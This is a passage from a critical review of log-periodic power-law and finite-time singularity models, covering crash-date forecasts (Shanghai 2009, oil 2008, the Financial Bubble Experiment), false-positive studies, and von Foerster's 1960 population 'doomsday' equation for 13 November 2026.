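| 9 | 127.8 | 127.8 | 128.7 |
| 12 | 140.0 | 140.0 | 140.0 |
| 15 | 155.0 | 154.3 | 152.3 |
| 17 | 167.9 | 165.3 | 161.1 |
| 18 | 177.8 | 171.4 | 165.7 |

The two power laws differ by less than 0.1% throughout the first year, although at the end of it one bubble has six months left and the other eighteen. They are still within 0.5% of each other in month 15. One month before the earlier t_c, the gap is only 1.6%, smaller than the random monthly steps of about 5% in the Nasdaq of the 1970s and 1980s.

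The curves agree because a later t_c can offset a lower m. In a power law, the growth rate rises at the proportional rate (1 − m)/(t_c − t). In month 6 this is 0.2/12 for the first curve and 0.4/24 for the second, or 1.7% a month for both. We can estimate that ratio from early data, but we can estimate m and t_c separately much less precisely.

Detecting acceleration is easier than pinning down t_c. Suppose the first curve is correct and the thirteen monthly prices scatter around it with independent errors of 1%. Using the second curve instead would raise the expected squared error by less than 0.2%, while using the best exponential would raise it by about 9%. With errors of 5%, the exponential would raise it by only about 0.4%. Noisy data therefore provide weak evidence of acceleration and far weaker evidence for one t_c over another.

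Oscillations can help, because the intervals between peaks shrink by a constant ratio. Three peaks at times t_1, t_2 and t_3 are enough to calculate the critical time:

t_c = (t_2² − t_1·t_3)/(2t_2 − t_1 − t_3)

Peaks in months 0, 12 and 18 put the critical time, t_c, in month 24. If noise moves the third peak to month 19, t_c becomes 28.8, and if noise moves it to month 17, t_c becomes 20.6. A one-month error in the third peak shifts the forecast by three to five months. The calculation also works only if the peaks belong to a log-periodic pattern.

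### Sloppiness

Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, call this problem sloppiness, a term from the study of complex models. A model is sloppy if its error depends strongly on some combinations of parameters and hardly at all on others. Near the best fit, the error surface then resembles a long, narrow valley, and the parameters can change a lot along the valley floor with little effect on the error.

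They measured the valley in the fitting error for the Hang Seng index by fitting the LPPLS curve to the 834 days before the 1987 crash from 20,000 starting points and keeping the best result. Each eigenvalue measures the curvature of the error in one direction, which shows how fast the fit worsens that way. For log prices, the eigenvalues ranged from 41,600 down to 0.0000186, a ratio of more than two billion, and the flattest direction was almost exactly a change in t_c alone. They found similar gaps between eigenvalues for every crash they fitted, both just before a crash and on ordinary days.

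That ratio depends partly on the units. Measuring t_c in years instead of days would multiply the curvature with respect to t_c by 365², or about 133,000, without improving the forecast. The eigenvalues alone therefore do not give the uncertainty in days.

Brée and colleagues tested this more directly with a simulation. They took the curve fitted to the Hang Seng before the crash and added noise that resembled the real deviations from it, with 94% of each day's deviation carrying over to the next. They produced 1,000 artificial series this way, then fitted the formula to each one as it lengthened towards the known t_c.

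The average estimate across the 1,000 series settled on the true date about 60 trading days in advance. An analyst has only one series, however, and the estimates from single series had a standard deviation of about half the time remaining, or 30 days when 60 trading days were left. Two standard deviations either side of the true date then run from the present day to 120 trading days ahead, so, as Brée and colleagues put it, the crash "can occur any day at 95% confidence".

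This was a favourable case. The data followed an LPPLS curve, and the 1987 crash was chosen because the formula fits it better than it fits other crashes. Real prices may follow some other process, and then the uncertainty would be larger.

Researchers often estimate the uncertainty in t_c by moving the start and end of the data window and collecting the resulting dates. Brée and colleagues object that the dates scatter because t_c is poorly determined, and that the scatter need not match the true uncertainty. The published ranges for t_c were narrower than those in their favourable test, which suggests overconfidence. Brée and colleagues recommend Bayesian estimation, which weighs every combination of parameters by how well it explains the data and so includes those that fit almost as well as the best one.

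They also doubt that the oscillations matter much for estimating t_c. When they set C to zero and fitted real prices with the power law alone, t_c was only slightly less precise. They think the main risk lies in fitting any curve that diverges. Sornette and Johansen, however, think the oscillations greatly improve the estimate, and this disagreement bears on whether the oscillations exist.

### Is the pattern there before the last year?

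A curve with seven or nine parameters can match many price records, including some with no special structure. The economist James Feigenbaum helped start this field in 1996 with one of the first papers on log-periodic patterns in share prices, but later questioned the evidence. In *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* (2001), he fitted the extended formula to the S&P 500 from January 1980 to September 1987 and found two good solutions. One had t_c on 14 November 1987 and a total squared error of 4.02. The other had t_c on 30 September and a smaller error, 3.36, but its exponent was 1.06, which is inconsistent with the theory. The formula also fitted prices in the year and a half before a fall of only 0.84% in December 1985.

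Feigenbaum's main argument is that daily changes in the log price offer a cleaner test for log-periodic curves than the log price itself. Each day's log price has a correlation of 0.9994 with the previous day's, so a few chance runs of rises and falls can look like waves. The correlation between successive daily changes is only 0.15. If the expected log price follows a log-periodic curve, its daily changes must do so too.

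Feigenbaum regressed the daily changes on the changes the formula predicts, allowing for constant drift and longer gaps over weekends. To judge the result, he repeated the fit on 20 simulated random walks with the same average change and variance, and counted how many had a log-periodic term at least as strong.

| Data | Simulated random walks with a term at least as strong | t_c |
|---|---|---|
| January 1980 to September 1987 | 1 of 20 | 7 October 1987 |
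| January 1980 to 5 June 1986 | 5 of 20 | 19 June 1986 |
| January 1980 to 5 June 1986, with the curve's shape taken from the full record | 14 of 20 | 7 October 1987 |

On the full record, the oscillations are borderline significant at the 5% level. Without the last 16 months, they are not significant, and the best fit predicts a crash two weeks after the shortened record ends. The smooth acceleration is not significant even on the full record, since 6 of the 20 random walks matched it.

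Sornette and Johansen (2001), in *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, replied that no one can study a critical point after discarding the 15% of the data closest to it, and that a physicist who did so in a laboratory would also get poor estimates. They would have rejected the June 1986 forecast because its fitted transition time of 1,285 years makes no sense, and the 1985 fit because its exponent was 3.53. They accept an alarm only if neighbouring windows give similar results, and their own forecasts used data that ended within a few months of t_c. They attributed the weak acceleration term to the difficulty of measuring acceleration in very noisy data.

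Feigenbaum replied in *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* (2001) that this defence is circular because it depends on the crash having been a critical point, which is the claim to be proved. Dropping the final data would be a mistake if he were estimating t_c, but he was testing whether the pattern was present throughout the boom, as the theory requires. He also pointed out that researchers in this field, including Sornette and Johansen, often drop the last weeks or months of data before a crash.

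Feigenbaum has the better argument on this point. By Johansen and colleagues' own account, the fourth oscillation ended about a year before the crash, so several oscillations should have been visible by June 1986. But Feigenbaum's evidence is thin. With only 20 simulations, the difference between one match and five could easily be chance, and failing to find a pattern in noisy daily changes does not show that none exists.

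The two sides also disagreed about filters. Sornette and Johansen argue that limits on m and ω help separate real bubbles from accidental fits, and report that these parameters are similar in many crashes. Feigenbaum replied that a search confined to certain values will find similar ones. Outsiders could not settle the matter, because Sornette and Johansen wrote that they were "obviously not going to divulge our technique" for predicting crashes. Filimonov and Sornette's procedure later made the fitting reproducible, but forecasts published in advance are a more convincing test.

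### A test on simulated transitions

One way around the shortage of crashes is to repeatedly simulate a system with sudden transitions. Petrillo (2021), in *Verification and Validation of Log-Periodic Power Law Models*, used a chaotic system of five equations, originally a model of how moving fluids generate magnetic fields. One of its variables stays near zero for long periods, then surges and collapses. For each of 565 runs, Petrillo took the true critical time to be the start of the last fall of at least 15%.

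The analysis cut the data off when the variable had reached a half, a third or a quarter of its eventual peak. It then estimated t_c with Filimonov and Sornette's procedure, taking the median over many windows. If the formula captured only what happens just before a transition, the errors should grow as the cut-off moves earlier. They grew slightly, but no difference between the cut-offs was statistically significant (p = 0.49, 0.35 and 0.81). Petrillo concludes that the procedure withstands Feigenbaum's criticism. A rival procedure that first removes an exponential trend produced errors about a hundred times larger.

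The result supports the choice of fitting method more than it supports the forecasts. Petrillo reports how the errors compare but not how large they are, so three sets of equally poor estimates would pass the same test. The study also measures the accuracy of t_c, whereas Feigenbaum asked whether the oscillations were present in daily price changes. Petrillo adds that the simulated transitions are extreme by the standards of financial crashes, since the variable repeatedly falls almost to zero. The surges before these falls are so large that they are much easier to detect than the one that preceded October 1987.

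## Oil in 2008 and Shanghai in 2009: log-periodic forecasts made in advance

Forecasts issued before the outcome avoid many of the doubts about the 1987 fits, because forecasters must choose the data window and filters before the market turns. Didier Sornette, one of the model's inventors, led a group at ETH Zurich that made several such forecasts. The best known concern the price of oil and the Shanghai stock market.

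### Two forecasts that came true

Yan and colleagues, who belonged to the group, give these details of the two forecasts.

| | Oil | Shanghai Composite index |
|---|---|---|
| Date of analysis | June 2008 | 10 July 2009 |
| Last price used | 23 May 2008 | 9 July 2009 |
| 60% window for t_c | not given | 17 to 27 July 2009 |
| 80% window for t_c | 17 May to 14 July 2008 | 10 July to 10 August 2009 |
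| Actual peak | 3 July 2008 | 4 August 2009 |

Oil began to fall steeply on 11 July, and by December it had dropped from about $145 a barrel to less than $40. The Shanghai index fell 22% in August, the largest fall among 89 national and regional indices that month.

Both peaks lie inside the 80% windows, but the evidence is stronger for Shanghai. The group posted that forecast on a public server, which recorded the date. The oil window comes from an analysis written after the crash, although it uses only prices from before the crash. The window also opens six days before the last of those prices. The group kept only fits with t_c less than six months ahead, which ruled out any later date for the end of the bubble.

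The Shanghai peak fell eight days outside the 60% window. The group had repeated the analysis with data up to 14 July and narrowed the 80% window to 19 July–3 August, but did not publish the result. The peak came one day after that window closed, although Chinese shares had already dropped by more than 5% on 29 July, within the window. Whether the revised forecast was correct therefore depends on which date marks the end of the bubble.

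The theory does not settle what counts as a successful forecast, because a bubble can end without a crash, as MIT Technology Review (2009) noted in its report on the Shanghai forecast. Almost every boom eventually slows, so a forecaster needs to specify in advance how large a change would count as a success and how soon it must come.

### The forecasts that nobody counts

Yan and colleagues list the oil and Shanghai forecasts as successful case studies. They also mention a 2007 forecast for the Chinese market, which the group had announced at a hedge-fund conference in Stockholm but not published. Outsiders cannot calculate a success rate from forecasts like these, because they don't know how many others the group made.

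Suppose a group makes 40 forecasts, each with a 30% chance of coming true by luck. About 12 will succeed. If the group publishes those 12 and two of the failures, its success rate appears to be 86%.

At least one public forecast by Sornette failed. In 2002 he and Wei-Xing Zhou described the falling S&P 500 as an "anti-bubble", a decline with log-periodic oscillations that lengthen over time. They expected the index to recover until around the start of 2003 and then fall severely until the first half of 2004. Instead, the index reached its low in October 2002 and rose 26% during 2003.

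Selective reporting affects historical tests too. *The timing of the popping* (Gustavsson, Levén and Sjögren, 2016) reports that earlier studies had presented only successful predictions. The paper fitted the model to a selection of historical bubbles and found that most of the predicted end dates were accurate, but the predictions depended heavily on when the analyst made them. A sample of known bubbles can show how well the model dates an ending, but not how often it signals a bubble when there is none.

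Gustavsson and colleagues also found that outside events seemed to influence when a bubble ended. They propose treating t_c as the start of a period in which bad news could burst the bubble. This interpretation is plausible, but it makes a forecast harder to refute unless the period has an end date.

### Sealed forecasts

In September 2009 the mathematical physicist John Baez, in a comment on *SSE Composite Index Bubble II* (2009), asked for a more precise statement of what the theory predicts and for many more trials, kept secret so that the forecasts could not influence prices. Two months later Sornette's group began a similar project, *The Financial Bubble Experiment* (Sornette, Woodard and colleagues, 2009), to test whether it could identify bubbles before they ended and whether it could forecast the end dates better than chance.

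The group wanted to record its forecasts without affecting the market or becoming liable for investors' losses, so it sealed them as follows:

1. Write the forecast in a document and keep it private.
2. Run the document through a hash function, which turns it into a short string of letters and numbers. Any change to the document produces a different string.
3. Publish the string on a public server that records the date, along with the date on which the document will be opened.
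4. Publish the document about six months later. Anyone can then recompute the string and check that the forecast has not changed.

The group promised to open every sealed forecast, including the failures. This guards against selective reporting if the group had no forecasts elsewhere, and it said it was not running a similar experiment in another outlet.

To choose the assets, the group scanned thousands of price series each week and fitted the LPPLS curve to many windows of each. It picked the series with the strongest patterns, then made ten artificial versions of each by adding resampled errors to the fitted curve. The spread of t_c across all these fits gave the forecast windows. Brée and colleagues' objection applies to these windows, because the scatter of fitted dates need not equal the true uncertainty.

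The first round covered four assets. The group sealed three forecasts on 2 November 2009 and the fourth, for cotton, on 23 December. It opened all four on 3 May 2010.

| Asset | 60% window for t_c | What happened | The group's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil's Ibovespa share index | 27 October to 29 November 2009 | Growth stopped; an 11% fall came about two weeks after even the 90% window had closed | success |
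| Merrill Lynch index of European corporate bonds | 27 October 2009 to 16 January 2010 | Annual growth had slowed from 20% to 9.1% before the forecast; the largest later fall was 0.7% | the bubble had already ended |
| Gold, in dollars | 5 November 2009 to 25 February 2010 | A 13% fall over 68 days began in the window | success |
| Cotton futures | 31 December 2009 to 16 March 2010 | A 12% fall over 32 days began in the window, but the price then rebounded | unclear |

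Two successes out of four is a modest result, and both are open to dispute. The gold window covers about 60% of the six months between sealing and opening, so a change at a random time in that period would probably have fallen inside it. Nine days after the group declared that gold was no longer in a bubble, it again listed gold as a bubble, this time priced in Swiss francs. Gold futures priced in dollars kept rising until August 2011.

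### Who keeps the score?

The group could not change its sealed forecasts, but it could still choose how to judge them. It had not defined success in advance, and it acknowledged that a precise definition would have been desirable. When it opened the forecasts, it looked at the largest fall since each forecast, the share of days on which the price rose, and a smoothed growth rate. It also applied a "bubble index" that it had developed in the meantime.

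In a random walk with typical daily steps of 1%, the largest fall from a peak over six months averages about 12%, so falls of 11% to 13% are weak evidence that a bubble has burst. A fall that begins inside a narrow forecast window is more informative. The group said it expected mostly moderate corrections, because great crashes occur only once or twice a decade and waiting for them would take too long.

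In the second round, reported in another instalment of *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2010) named seven assets and gave end dates for four: palladium, platinum, the Nasdaq and an index of US property companies. In the third, also reported in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Woodard, Sornette and Fedorovsky (2010) named 27 assets on 11 November 2010 and gave end dates for 25. They opened the forecasts on 2 May 2011 and scored each from −1 (worst) to 1 (best), a method they called "somewhat subjective".

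For the existence of a bubble, 24 of the 27 assets scored 1 and three scored 0. The end-date scores covered 23 of the 25 forecasts and were lower: 15 forecasts scored 1, five scored 0 and three scored −1.

These forecasts were far from independent. At least 20 of the 25 assets had a major correction within three days of 10 November, the last date in the data, and those assets account for at least 13 of the 15 top scores. Many were share indices or commodities that moved together. If a single market-wide fall produced most of the successes, the third round provides little more evidence than one correct forecast.

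Cotton appeared in all three rounds. An analyst who keeps warning of the same bubble will eventually be right about its end, so a fair score must also count the earlier warnings.

Yan and colleagues demonstrate a better way to score forecasts on a related problem. They adapted the LPPLS curve to accelerating falls and tried to predict rebounds in the S&P 500, defining a rebound as a day whose price was the lowest in the 200 days before and after it. They trained the method on data from before 1975 and tested it on the years up to June 2009. Each alarm lasted at least 40 days. To score the method, they compared the share of rebounds it missed with the share of all days spent under an alarm.

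Alarms placed at random on 20% of days should catch about 20% of rebounds, so a useful method has to catch more. Yan and colleagues report that theirs did considerably better than random. But that was a historical test, and the Financial Bubble Experiment did not include a comparison with random forecasts.

### 0.2% or 85% false positives?

Published estimates of the LPPLS model's false positive rate vary widely. The lowest comes from Lin, Ren and Sornette's *A Consistent Model of ‘Explosive’ Financial Bubbles With Mean-Reversing Residuals*. Their version of the model assumes that the price keeps returning to the LPPLS curve during a bubble, so the residuals (the gaps between the price and the curve) should be stationary. In the original model, the residuals could accumulate like a random walk and carry the price ever further from the curve.

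Lin and colleagues tested this version on 2,000 artificial price series without bubbles. The series came from a GARCH model, in which large price changes tend to follow other large ones, with settings estimated from the S&P 500 for 1950–2008. Half had random lengths of 750 to 1,500 days, and the rest had 1,500 days. When they fitted the curve to each series, the exponent, frequency and oscillation size all fell within the usual limits in fewer than 0.2% of cases.

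They then fitted the curve to 563 overlapping windows of the real S&P 500, each 750 trading days long. Fourteen windows (about 2.5%) passed, compared with the one or so expected from a false positive rate of 0.2%. The residuals were stationary in all 14, and Lin and colleagues report that all of these windows preceded well-known crashes.

Brée and colleagues object to that count. They defined a crash fairly leniently, as a fall of more than 15% within 12 weeks, and found 12 in the period. Of the five bubbles Lin and colleagues had identified, only those in 1987 and 1998 ended in such a crash. By this definition, the other three, in 1994, 1997 and 1999, were false alarms, and ten of the 12 crashes came without an alarm.

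Defenders can reply that outside shocks cause some crashes, and that a bubble can end without a crash. If so, a phrase like "well-known crashes" is too loose to test whether the forecasts succeeded. Forecasters have to define success in advance, because otherwise they can search for a notable fall after every alarm.

Even if the true false-alarm rate were 0.2%, the group would get about ten false alarms each time it scanned 5,000 series without bubbles. Whether most alarms were real would then depend on how common bubbles are, which cannot be estimated by simulating bubble-free prices.

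The highest estimates come from *Log-periodicity* by Grobys (2025), of the University of Vaasa in Finland, which examined a common significance test for LPPLS patterns. The analyst fits the curve with its parameters kept within the usual limits, then runs an ADF test on the residuals. Rejecting a unit root in favour of stationarity counts as evidence for the bubble.

Grobys used the S&P 500 in two forms: monthly from 1871 to 2022, and daily from 1980 to 1986. For each, the procedure was as follows:

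1. Calculate the change in the log price in each period.
2. Draw changes at random, allowing repeats, and add them up to form an artificial price series of the same length. This keeps the typical size of the changes but destroys any log-periodic pattern.
3. Fit the LPPLS curve and compute the ADF statistic of the residuals.
4. Repeat 1,000 times.

A test at the 1% level should reject in about ten of the 1,000 series. With the standard critical value of −2.57, it rejected in 848 of the monthly series and 828 of the daily ones. At the 5% level, it rejected in 969 and 959.

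As in Chen and colleagues' cointegration test for AI share prices, the standard critical value is too lenient for residuals. Fitting seven parameters keeps the residuals small and pulls them back towards zero, whether or not the curve describes a real pattern. Grobys therefore used a bootstrap, repeating the whole fitting procedure on the artificial series to obtain critical values. The results for the real data changed as follows.

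| Data | ADF statistic of residuals | Verdict with standard critical value | Bootstrap p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, monthly, 1871–2022 | −3.23 | significant at 1% | 0.596 |
| S&P 500, daily, 1980–1986 | −2.62 | significant at 1% | 0.813 |
| Gold futures, daily, 2015–2024 | −4.62 | significant at 1% | 0.058 |

The p-value is the share of randomly generated series with a statistic at least as extreme. By this measure, more than half of these series looked at least as log-periodic as the S&P 500, even when the S&P 500 data were daily prices from the years before the 1987 crash. Only the gold result remains borderline.

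The 0.2% and 85% results conflict less than they appear to, because the two studies applied limits to their fits differently. Lin and colleagues first rejected any fit outside the limits, which removed almost all of their artificial series. Grobys forced every fit to stay inside the limits, so poor fits tended to settle on the boundary and only the residual test could filter them out. The studies also set different limits. Lin and colleagues required a frequency ω of at least 6, so they would have discarded the half of the artificial monthly series with ω below 5.9.

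Grobys suggests that GARCH simulations understate false positives because real volatility is more persistent. That cannot explain the gap, because drawing changes at random removes the persistence of volatility. The higher false-positive rate therefore applies to analysts who restrict the fit and rely on the standard ADF table, not to every use of the model. But stationary residuals alone provide almost no evidence of a bubble.

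Grobys also tested the same artificial prices for an explosive root, using a single ADF regression on each whole series. At the 1% level, the test rejected the unit-root null in 13% of the monthly series and 8.7% of the daily ones. These rates are much lower than 85% but still far too high, probably because the usual critical values don't account for the market's upward drift. With bootstrap critical values, the test found evidence of an explosive root in the monthly S&P 500 (p = 0.037) but not in the daily data.

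### Counting fits instead of trusting one

An LPPLS fit can change greatly when the data start a few weeks earlier or later. The confidence indicator, which Sornette and others introduced in 2015, measures how much a bubble signal depends on the start date. It is the share of windows, all ending on the same day, in which the fitted curve passes a set of filters.

Shu and Zhu (2019), in *Detection of Chinese Stock Market Bubbles with LPPLS Confidence Indicator*, calculated it for the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. For each end date they used 141 windows, from 750 trading days down to 50 in steps of five. Among other conditions, a fit had to:

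- put t_c no further ahead than a fifth of the window's length
- contain enough oscillations to be distinguishable from noise
- stay within 15% of the actual price throughout
- have stationary residuals

The end date moved forward five trading days at a time from March 2005 to April 2018, which gave 89,958 windows. The indicator rose before each of the market's three best-known peaks.

| Peak | Highest reading shortly before | Qualifying windows out of 141 | Later fall |
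|---|---|---|---|
| 16 October 2007 | 0.27 | about 38 | more than 70% in a year |
| 3 August 2009 | 0.10, on 28 July | about 14 | more than 25% by 31 August |
| 12 June 2015 | 0.118, on 11 June | about 17 | more than 42% by 26 August |

The main improvement is that a chance fit in one window can no longer produce a strong signal. In the first round of the Financial Bubble Experiment, the Ibovespa forecast used 69 qualifying windows out of 212 (33%), whereas the bond forecast used 11 out of 619 (1.8%). A rule that required a high share of qualifying fits would have excluded the bond index, the only asset whose bubble had ended before the forecast.

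The 141 windows still share their most recent prices, so 14 qualifying fits are much weaker evidence than 14 independent ones. Shu and Zhu did not set a threshold in advance either. They treat a reading of 0.10 in 2009 as a successful warning, but evaluating that claim also requires knowing how often the indicator reaches 0.10 without a crash. The indicator also gave signals in late 2016 and September 2017, which they interpret as signs of a possible new bubble rather than false alarms. The stationarity filter is also vulnerable to Grobys's criticism.

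The indicator was not designed to estimate t_c more precisely. Shu and Zhu's 60% windows contain both the 2007 and 2015 peaks. But some of the fits behind those windows used prices up to five days before the 2007 peak and one day before the 2015 peak, so an analyst could not have run them a few months earlier.

### A gold forecast that is still open

The gold result in Grobys's bootstrap study comes from an earlier forecast in *Is gold in the process of a bubble formation?*, where Grobys fitted the LPPLS curve to gold futures from December 2015 to June 2024 and put the critical time on 6 October 2029. Other versions of the fit gave dates up to 5 November 2029, a range Grobys describes as unusually narrow.

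The narrow range is less reassuring than it seems because the fitted frequency in all these versions was about 15, the highest value the procedure allowed. Estimates that stop at the same boundary will agree whether or not the boundary is correct. Filimonov and Sornette's upper limit of 13 would have ruled the fit out.

The paper's date for the critical time appears to contain a conversion error. The 2,147 observations are trading days and span eight and a half years. The fitted t_c lies 1,936 observations after the last one, but the paper counts these as calendar days. At the sample's rate of about 250 observations a year, the critical time would fall in early 2032.

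Grobys reports that the model identified the gold bubbles that peaked in 1974 and 1980, but it put the end of the next one in July 2007, four years before the actual peak. Grobys calls this a false positive and suggests that investors leaving the US housing market pushed gold higher than the model predicted.

The critical date is years away, but the fitted curve also implies a gold price for every day before it. For early October 2025, it gives about $2,500 to $2,600 an ounce, depending on how the days are counted. Gold passed $4,000 that month, more than 50% above the forecast.

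## World population and 13 November 2026: a singularity date that has passed

The date of one singularity forecast has already passed. In November 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and his University of Illinois colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. A month before the date, DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, put the actual population at around 8.3 billion.

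### The doomsday equation

Fruit flies in a bottle multiply more slowly as the bottle fills, because they compete for the same food. Von Foerster's group argued that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate. A larger population may protect itself better against hazards, so its growth rate could rise with its size. The group assumed that the growth rate is proportional to N^(1/k), where N is the number of people. Solving this equation gives

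N = K/(t_c − t)^k

With k = 1 this is the hyperbola from the first section. The group estimated the three constants by least squares from 24 estimates of world population, reaching from the time of Christ to the 1950s:

- t_c = 2026.87 ± 5.50 years
- K = 179 ± 14 billion
- k = 0.990 ± 0.009

The data typically deviated from the curve by about 7%. On this curve, the doubling time is about half the time left until 13 November 2026. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

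The fit to the early centuries is less certain than the 7% suggests. The equation gives about 95 million people in year 0, whereas *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001) gives about 300 million. Johansen and Sornette also point out that all population figures for past centuries come from some kind of statistical regression. A smooth curve that fits them closely may partly be matching the smoothness of earlier models.

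The stated error covers every date from May 2021 to May 2032, so the data could not identify the year, much less the day. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen says in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) that Friday 13 November was chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the date was a joke. The fitted value of 2026.87 does fall in mid-November, but an error of five and a half years is too large for the decimals to be meaningful.

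### Thirty years ahead of the curve

The table compares the equation's values with actual mid-year population. The actual figures come from MakeMeChart's *World Population Growth* up to 1990 and from *World Population (2024 and historical)* (2024) after that. The last two columns give the average continuous growth rate since the previous row.

| Year | Curve, billions | Actual, billions | Actual relative to curve | Growth per year, curve | Growth per year, actual |
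|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.81 | 3.03 | +8% | | |
| 1970 | 3.31 | 3.70 | +12% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.01 | 4.44 | +11% | 1.9% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.10 | 5.32 | +4% | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 7.01 | 6.17 | −12% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 11.2 | 7.02 | −38% | 4.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 28.6 | 7.89 | −72% | 9.3% | 1.2% |
| 2024 | 76 | 8.16 | −89% | 24% | 0.9% |

For three decades, the world's population exceeded the equation's prediction. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that it was still above the prediction in 1994, halfway to the singularity. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the equation began to lose accuracy around 1993, and interpolating between the rows for 1990 and 2000 gives nearly the same date.

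Even in 2000 the hyperbola compared well with expert opinion. It put world population 14% too high. In 1945 Frank Notestein, a leading American demographer, had projected 3.3 billion for 2000, which was 47% too low, although he was looking 15 years further ahead.

The growth rate departed from the curve much earlier than the level did. It peaked in 1963, according to Statistics Times' *world population*, at about 2.1%, according to the World Bank data in FRED's *Population Growth for World*. By the 1980s it was well below the curve's rate, but in 1987 the systems scientist Stuart Umpleby could still publish a letter in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists the letter among the follow-ups to the 1960 article. The title was correct because the fast growth of the 1960s had put the population ahead of the curve, and slower growth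 took decades to erase that lead. Anyone who compared growth rates instead of levels could have seen the departure about ten years sooner.

The number of people added each year peaked at nearly 94 million in 1990, according to Statistics Times. Since then, population growth has been slower than linear.

### Why the acceleration stopped

"He didn't allow for the possibility that people might choose to have fewer children," Cohen told Gibbs. A model that the economist Michael Kremer published in 1993, and that Johansen and Sornette summarise, makes clear why this choice matters so much. Kremer made two assumptions:

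1. Technology improves at a rate proportional to the number of people, since more people have more ideas.
2. Output per person stays at subsistence level, so every improvement in technology feeds additional people and nobody becomes richer.

If the population doubles, technology improves twice as fast, and the population must then grow twice as fast to keep output per person at subsistence. The growth rate is proportional to the population, so the population follows a hyperbola with k = 1.

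The second assumption fails once families use better technology to raise their living standards instead of having more children. Global Issues' *Growing or shrinking?* (2024) reports United Nations figures showing that women have on average one child fewer than they did around 1990. In more than half of all countries, the average is below 2.1 children per woman, the number needed to keep a population constant in the long run without migration. The global birth rate is roughly half what it was in 1960, according to Shendruk.

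### A warning or a forecast?

Cohen's criticism applies to the equation but not to the whole article, which ended by calling for lower birth rates. Von Foerster's group proposed a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to hold the population at a chosen level, and calculated that this would mean cutting the birth rate by about half. TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) said that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population and was using the equation to get attention.

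Luis Rocha, who discussed the "doomsday" article with von Foerster, recalls in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that it was a tongue-in-cheek way to show how hopeless a model with fixed rules is for a system that adapts. He says it was also meant to persuade people to limit population growth before finite resources did. MacEachern examined von Foerster's papers for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026) and found that von Foerster and his co-authors first planned to write that humanity would "choke" to death, then settled on "squeezed". Von Foerster had trained as a magician and never broke character, even when he answered critics in *Science*. MacEachern does not think the archive fully settles what von Foerster intended.

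Reading the article as a warning is more convincing, partly because its subtitle makes the forecast conditional on past growth continuing. But the group also wrote that it could predict doomsday to within about ten years, and readers could hardly tell which parts to take literally. The conditional statement remains true because the population did not keep growing as before, but the curve failed as a forecast.

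### The next date: 2052

Johansen and Sornette returned to the question with more data: world population and output since year 0, the Dow Jones extended back to 1790, the S&P 500 from 1871, and several regional stock indices. They concluded that population and the economy were both heading for a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years.

The population analysis used the LPPLS curve with a negative exponent, so that the population itself becomes infinite at t_c. The curve's seven parameters were fitted to 18 data points. The best fit put t_c in 2056, the second-best in 2079, and a power law without oscillations in 2078. The fit was then repeated with the latest data removed or one more data point added.

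| Data end in | Critical time | Years left |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | 2056 | 58 |
| October 1999 | 2062 | 62 |

Thirty more years of data moved the estimated singularity 28 years later, so it was hardly closer in 1999 than in 1970. When growth slows, the best-fitting curve gives a later t_c. Johansen and Sornette set the 1970 result aside as a discrepancy. The other fits range from 2043 to 2062, which gives "2052 ± 10". This range is the spread of results from overlapping data, and Brée and colleagues' objection to such ranges applies here too.

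The agreement between the population and economic dates is also weaker than it appears. For output and the share indices, Johansen and Sornette first fixed t_c at dates between 2040 and 2060. A power law fitted reasonably well for each date because the exponent adjusted, moving from −1.10 to −1.40 for the S&P 500. When they estimated t_c from the data, only the two long US indices gave reliable results, 2068 for the Dow and 2067 for the S&P 500. A more complex log-periodic fit to the Dow gave 2053, but another solution with an error only 0.01% larger gave 2046, and a third with an error 0.3% larger gave 2067.

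They knew that population growth had been slowing since about 1970. They answered that real systems never reach a mathematical singularity. A coin spinning on a table, for example, whirls faster and faster as it settles, until friction abruptly stops it. The slowdown could similarly mean that humanity had entered the transition to a new regime. Growth peaked about 80 years before t_c, a gap of only 4% of the period studied.

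But those 80 years contain most of the growth that the model predicts. On a simple hyperbola with t_c in 2052, the population grows 25-fold between year 0 and 1970, and a further 82-fold by 2051. The defence also makes the theory very hard to refute with population data, since both faster and slower growth would count as signs of an approaching singularity.

The Dow fit's nearer prediction was a level of 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020, but the index ended 2020 at about 30,600. It had grown by about 5% a year from 11,000 at the start of 2000, slower than the 7% average for 1930–2000 that Sornette had given as evidence of acceleration.

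### Two more decades of share prices

Grobys (2023), in *A finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the US equity market*, used monthly S&P 500 data from January 1871 to November 2022 to re-estimate the date as June 2050, with a 95% confidence interval from December 2043 to December 2050. Johansen and Sornette's date of 2052 lies outside that interval, so Grobys concluded that the singularity would come significantly earlier than they had expected.

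The procedure does not support that conclusion. Grobys first fitted a power law without oscillations, which put the critical time at the earliest date allowed, one month after the end of the data. Grobys then added the oscillations and ran the fit from eleven starting values of the frequency ω. The runs stopped at different local minima, with critical times from 2038 to 2055. The confidence interval is for the average of these eleven dates, and seven of them lie outside it. More starting values would narrow the interval without adding information about share prices.

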